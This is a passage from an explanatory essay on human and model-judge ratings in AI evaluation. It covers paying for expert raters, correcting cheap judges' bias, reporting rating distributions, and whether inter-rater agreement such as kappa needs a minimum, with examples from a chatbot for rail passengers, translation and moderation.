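Sometimes the difference between systems is too small to detect with any affordable number of judgments. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a one-point difference between translation systems on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgments, even without rater noise. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were less than three points apart.

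#### Better-qualified raters

A rater whose score differences have half the standard deviation of an ordinary rater's provides as much information as four ordinary raters, and so is worth up to four times the price. But much of the variation may come from the questions, which expertise won't reduce. A better reason to pay for expertise is that ordinary raters may all make the same mistake, such as believing that a non-refundable ticket can never be refunded.

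*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found a trade-off like the railway company's when training models on five tasks. Cheap labels with errors were more useful when the budget was small. Good labels cost $1 each and weak ones cost $0.10. It was best to buy only weak labels with $64 or less, a mixture with $256 to $1,024, and only good labels with more than that. These thresholds are specific to those tasks and prices.

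Evaluators can also use a few expert ratings to correct many cheap ones. Suppose the ticket agents' score differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. If the company used only their 100 questions, it would estimate the difference between the chatbots with a mean squared error of 1.44/100, or 0.014. If a model judge can apply the strict protocol exactly as the human raters do, the company can use it to score answers to another 1,000 questions and subtract the estimated bias. The mean squared error is then $0.08^2 + 1/1000$, or 0.007, about half as large.

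*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for dividing a budget between a cheap, inaccurate rater and an expensive, accurate one so that the combined estimate is unbiased. The savings are largest when some examples are much harder to judge than others. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) use a similar correction to remove a model judge's bias when evaluating search results. These methods remove bias relative to the expensive rater, so any bias in that rater's judgments remains.

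### Alternatives to stricter instructions

A team whose raters disagree can average scores from more raters instead of changing the instructions. In the earlier sweater example, two raters per reply were enough to make the loose protocol more valid than the strict one. Recruiting raters with different backgrounds also makes a shared bias less likely.

Reporting the distribution of ratings is better when the disagreement is useful. For example, the new chatbot might get many more scores of 0 and 1 from passengers with disabilities, whose questions it misunderstands. Stricter instructions might have hidden this problem by making everyone give those answers a 7.

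The evaluators can also combine a comparison with diagnostic criteria. A rater first chooses which of the two answers they would rather send to the passenger, then marks any faults from a short list, such as a wrong price or a missing deadline. The evaluators use the choices to rank the chatbots, and developers use the marked faults to see what to fix. Raters choose first so that the list doesn't narrow what they consider. If they often prefer an answer with more marked faults, the list is probably missing something.

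Asking raters to mark faults after choosing a response takes longer than asking only for the choice. In JudgmentBench, lawyers took less than half as long to make a comparison as to complete a rubric. Raters may also look for faults that justify the choice they have already made, so agreement between the choice and the marked faults is weak evidence that either is correct. Having other people mark the faults without seeing the choices would give stronger evidence, but it costs more.

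Another option is to measure a narrow part of the construct strictly and name the result after what it measures. Annotators can easily agree on whether an answer states the correct refund, and this matters to passengers. The company should call the result "refund accuracy" instead of "helpfulness", and say that it doesn't cover clarity, tone or questions about anything else. Otherwise developers may improve refund accuracy at the expense of qualities the score leaves out.

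### Whether agreement needs a minimum

Many researchers won't use ratings unless agreement reaches some threshold, such as a kappa of 0.8. Stanford AIMS Lab's basic argument for a threshold is that a procedure that produces a different result each time it is applied to the same model can't be measuring anything about that model. A threshold also makes it harder for a team to pass off careless ratings as honest differences of opinion. Some fields use a threshold to certify raters. In one protocol for observing students' engagement, trainees must reach a kappa of 0.6 with a certified trainer before they start coding data.

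Thomas and colleagues prefer to use agreement to find the items and definitions that raters interpret differently. They note that recommended minimums for kappa range from 0.4 to 0.8 and often don't account for how common each label is. They also object when teams discuss disagreements until agreement reaches a threshold but don't report how they settled them, because this can erase legitimate differences of interpretation.

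A threshold can also reject good data. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of classroom videos in which observers often agreed more than 90% of the time but had low kappas, partly because they marked the same events at slightly different times. Even ratings with low overall agreement can contain a useful subset. If teachers with different backgrounds all recognize a moment as good tutoring, it is probably a clear example to show trainees.

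Agreement on single items can mislead. When translators in Riley and colleagues' study ranked systems on single documents, pairs of English-to-Chinese raters agreed less (an average Kendall's tau of 0.29) than pairs of English-to-German raters (0.40). But when the rankings used all the documents both raters had scored, the English-to-Chinese raters agreed more (0.85 compared with 0.69). A minimum tau of 0.35 on single documents would therefore have excluded the English-to-Chinese raters, even though they agreed more about which systems were best overall.

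Reliability matters for the final score rather than for each rater. Suppose a decision requires a score that correlates at least 0.80 with the construct. That correlation can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so the score needs a reliability of at least 0.64. A single rater would have to be that reliable alone, but if the score averages five raters, a single-rater reliability of about 0.26 is enough to reach that minimum. The reliability required of each rater therefore depends on the decision and the number of raters, so no single kappa threshold suits every use.

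Using agreement only as a diagnostic is also risky because a team can always call disagreements among its raters legitimate. The team should have to support that claim, for example by showing that raters give the same answers when they rate the items again, or that people with different experience disagree in predictable ways.

The case for requiring a minimum level of agreement on individual labels is strongest in policy enforcement, because one moderator may decide whether a post stays up, and two people who post the same thing should get the same treatment. Kraus and Kroll distinguish content that anyone can observe, such as a word count, from patterns that guidelines can define and from judgments that depend on personal beliefs. A high minimum is realistic for the first and often for the second. If moderators can't reach it because a rule depends on their beliefs, the company should rewrite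 the rule or have several people decide each case.

**To rank systems**, evaluators need a stable ranking, so the minimum reliability should apply to the ranking itself. They can split their items and raters into random halves and check whether both halves put the systems in the same order. Low agreement on single items is acceptable if there are enough items, but still worth investigating because raters may be applying different standards.

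The choice is less clear for **training signals**. A model can average out a lot of random noise over many examples, but it will also learn any bias that the raters share. A minimum agreement score that pushes a team toward rules such as "longer is better" could therefore do more damage than the disagreement it removes. Dorner and Hardt cite mixed evidence on whether reducing noise with repeated labels is worth the money. Repeated labels helped some decision-tree models when the labels were very noisy, but labeling more examples worked better for fine-tuning language models. For training data, agreement is more useful for finding unclear instructions than for deciding whether to use the data.

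Surveys of opinion shouldn't set a minimum level of agreement between people. It makes more sense to set a minimum for how often each person gives the same answer when asked again a few weeks later.
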